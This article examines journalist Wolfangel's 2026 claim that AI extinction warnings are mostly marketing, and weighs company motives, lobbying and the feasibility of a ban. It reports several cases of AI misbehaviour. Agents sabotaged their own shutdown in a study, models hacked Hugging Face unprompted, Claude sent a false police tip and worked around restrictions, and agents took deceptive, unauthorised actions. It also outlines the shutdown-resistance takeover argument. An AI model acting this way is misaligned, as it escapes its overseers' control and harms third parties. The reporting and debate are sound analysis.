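On 8 October 2026, Wolfangel appeared on "Holger ruft an" ("Holger calls"), a podcast by the German media criticism website Übermedien, to discuss extinction warnings, the public claims that AI could wipe out humanity. According to Übermedien's introduction to the episode, *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026), she thinks the leading AI companies' own stories heavily influence the media debate. In her view, the companies use fear mainly as marketing and pretend that their systems are too powerful to stop. "That is wrong," she told the host, Holger Klein. "Of course we can stop them."

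Wolfangel expects that if the AI companies carry on like this, their systems will one day hack critical infrastructure or destroy something else that people's lives depend on. She said this was not inevitable, because "you can also simply ban it". Übermedien cut something just before those words, so it is unclear whether she would ban only unsupervised agents or all development of such systems.

The debate had been growing since the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, one of them unreleased, had attacked the programming platform Hugging Face on their own during a safety test (taz, *KI von OpenAI unternimmt selbstständig Hackerangriff*, 2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warnings to the United Nations.

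### The case for the warnings

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments for safeguards, as Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways of verifying what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) adds that both called for restraint in developing AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

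These remarks were conditional, and neither man said when a catastrophe might happen. But a former Anthropic researcher, whom Übermedien cites without naming, claimed that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

The reasoning behind such claims starts with companies' efforts to build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, including AI research, so that each generation could help build the next. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. Developers shape a model's goals through training but cannot yet reliably check which goals it has learned. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more computing power. A very capable system might therefore resist shutdown and gather resources, even if its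 goal sounded harmless and it had no hatred of people. If it were also better at planning than the people trying to stop it, they might get only one attempt. People who accept this reasoning think it would be reckless to wait for proof of the danger.

Every step is open to doubt, and the last is the largest. A system that escaped control would still be far from able to kill everybody, because it would depend on data centres, electricity and the people who maintain both. But even a small probability matters when the loss would be so great. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5 per cent. Nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, so the figure is a better measure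 of experts' concern than of the danger, but it does show that the concern extends well beyond a few company heads.

Übermedien reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, considers the drastic warnings a sham debate, and links to his interview in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Mistral competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and strict rules for powerful models could affect it too. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's warnings because of his commercial interest has the same reason to distrust Mensch's dismissal of them.

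### Sincerity and marketing

Wolfangel's charge is about the companies' motives. If it is correct, it affects how much the companies should be trusted, but the warnings could still be true.

In July, Svenja Bergt, a journalist at the Berlin newspaper taz, offered a reason why companies might advertise a product by calling it dangerous. She commented that the excitement over the OpenAI incident suited the big technology companies because it sent a message they welcomed, "We are powerful". Customers and investors pay for capability, and a system that can break into another company's computers is obviously capable.

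There is good evidence that at least some of the fear is real and not marketing. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell then. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

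On 12 November 2026, non-profit organisations including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The companies' disclosures of their own incidents are weaker evidence of sincerity than they first appear. OpenAI disclosed the July attack itself, but the victim was another company, which could have disclosed it instead. On 9 October, the day after the podcast came out, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable",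 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

However, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British safety evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online, so the companies did not invent this behaviour to look powerful.

The strongest support for Wolfangel's suspicion comes from AI companies' lobbying. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.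 According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

A company might propose a weak law as a compromise to get any law through Congress. But the draft's threshold is hard to reconcile with Amodei's appeal to the Security Council three weeks earlier, because it may be too late to stop a danger that can be proved only when it is imminent. The record is consistent with people who believe their warnings and also want rules they can accept. "Mainly marketing" is probably too strong, although commercial interest does seem to affect what the companies ask for.

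In *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026), the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, suggests a supervisory body to inspect the American companies' systems. If outsiders could check what a model does, the public would not have to guess whether its maker was exaggerating.

### How the media tell it

Wolfangel also criticizes her fellow journalists. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wenn KI-Agenten losschwärmen* (2026) fits her description of their coverage. Its introduction stresses that "even" the heads of the AI companies are warning about the pace of development, as if a warning were more credible coming from the people selling the technology. She would consider it less credible for that reason.

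But German readers could easily find other views. taz ran Bergt's comment and another by Selina Hellfritsch, who blamed OpenAI's developers for the July incident. In *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?* (Bergt 2026), the IT ethics professor Judith Simon says that AI is clearly a danger, though not in the way it is usually presented. One of the country's largest newspapers published Mensch's interview. A handful of articles can't show what most of the coverage was like, and nobody seems to have tallied it.

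Wolfangel offered an alternative herself in an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which Die Zeit published in September. The headline quotes the complaint that nobody asks what we need this technology for in the first place. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her over a paper on the costs and racial bias of large language models, though the company has said that she resigned. She founded an independent research institute, and in autumn 2026 she won the award known as the Alternative Nobel Prize. In *Kämpferin für eine bessere Technologie*, Bergt (2026) summarizes Gebru's view that AI does not have to serve corporations.

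Gebru's criticism goes further than Wolfangel's, and an interviewer does not have to share it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), the podcaster Gil Duran asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. According to his summary, Gebru describes cult-like behaviour among technology executives and considers the new data centres largely unnecessary. The ideas of a marketing scheme and a cult do not fit together easily, since members of a cult believe what they preach. Wolfangel calls herself a fan of new technologies, and her objection in the podcast is to the claim that nobody can stop them.

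Gebru's question about purpose also has an answer that her supporters tend to overlook. More than a billion people now use AI, so many of them evidently find it useful. But they may not need the most powerful systems, which are the ones the extinction warnings are about.

### Whether anyone can stop it

On this point, Wolfangel is closer to the company heads than she suggests. Amodei and Altman asked for controls that would keep AI from becoming too powerful to rein in, which makes sense only if governments can still act. Her criticism better fits another argument, which Anthropic has long used to justify its existence: if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to lead its development. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to keep building AI, however dangerous it is.

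Stopping development is technically possible. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and governments already restrict their sale. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This suggests that controls on computing power can at least slow a developer down.

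The political obstacles are much greater. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", as Borenstein and Peltz report. Under the voluntary American alternative, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments do not oblige a company to stop if an auditor finds a problem.

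The lawsuit of 12 November seeks a halt under California's laws against unfair business practices. Even if the plaintiffs won, the ruling would bind only the five defendants, and other developers, possibly including Chinese ones, could carry on. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Smaller developers are a problem too. In July, taz reported that the lead of OpenAI and its rivals over open models was shrinking. People can download open models and run them on their own computers, so a government cannot recall them.

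A ban would also have to cover more than products. The July incident occurred during a test of an unreleased model, so a ban on selling such agents would not have prevented it. Neither would the AI Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Wolfangel is right that people could stop development, but "simply" understates the difficulty. It would take a law that covers research inside the companies, and probably an agreement between the United States and China.

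### People or systems

In her other Zeit piece from September, Wolfangel reports on a study by the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff. He and his team found that 38 per cent of AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). This figure depends heavily on the design of the test, so it does not mean that 38 per cent of agents in everyday use would do the same.

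The headline in Die Zeit reads, in translation, "The user wants to switch me off? 'That's murder', thinks the AI agent". No more than two weeks after the end of that month, Wolfangel was discussing with Klein why the media so often portray the technology as human. Editors usually write headlines, so this one may not be hers, but it is a good example of that portrayal.

Talk of murder is weak evidence of a will to live. The agents may have picked it up from stories about machines that do not want to die, just as Wolfangel suspected that Bard's declaration of love came from stories. The sabotage matters more, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown causes the same problem whatever it says. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It criticises the word "rogue" for misleadingly humanising the agents to suit clickbait headlines, but reports that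 increasingly concerned researchers are calling for a slowdown.

The study probably doesn't contradict "of course we can stop them" for today's systems, because a company that loses control of a test can still cut the power or the internet connection. Anthropic took a similar step in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). But stopping a system this way depends on somebody noticing in time, and in the Philadelphia case nobody did for weeks.

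Anthropic's report supports both sides of the argument over the source of the danger. People had given Claude its tasks and connected it to real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, but they had not asked for the actions it took. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

Hellfritsch convincingly blames the developers, but that does not explain why the behaviour occurs or how to prevent it. *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026), on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, points to training that rewards agents for independence and problem-solving. Agents trained this way found routes that nobody had planned or wanted. The institute warns of far greater consequences if companies or governments build such systems into critical infrastructure or military decision-making, and says automated attack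 and defence systems could conceivably escalate a conflict between them.

This is close to Wolfangel's own prediction. It requires only a difficult task, access to the wrong network and a developer who has not tested enough, even if the system has no hostile intention.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Wolfangel worried mainly about people misusing AI, such as criminals and spies. In the passages Übermedien quotes, her example is instead a company's own system that hacks infrastructure, which the company presumably never wanted. Her view of where serious harm could come from has therefore shifted towards the behaviour of the systems themselves.

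She had allowed for this in the bpb interview, where she expected tools to change the question. The July incident was the kind of evidence that had been missing three years earlier. She still blames people, but now mainly the companies that build the systems, whereas she used to worry mostly about people who might abuse them.

Her remedy has changed less. She already wanted society to decide what it would not use AI for, and a ban is one form of that decision, but she now says it more directly. Her forecast is also bolder than anything she said in 2023, although she says only "one day", which gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

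Wolfangel has not come closer to accepting the extinction warnings. Her worst case is an attack on infrastructure, which could kill many people but not wipe out humanity. Like her, Amodei fears that AI systems will act against people's wishes, and he wants governments to step in. They disagree about how severe the damage could be, and she has not publicly explained why an agent that could take down a power grid without being told to could never do anything worse.
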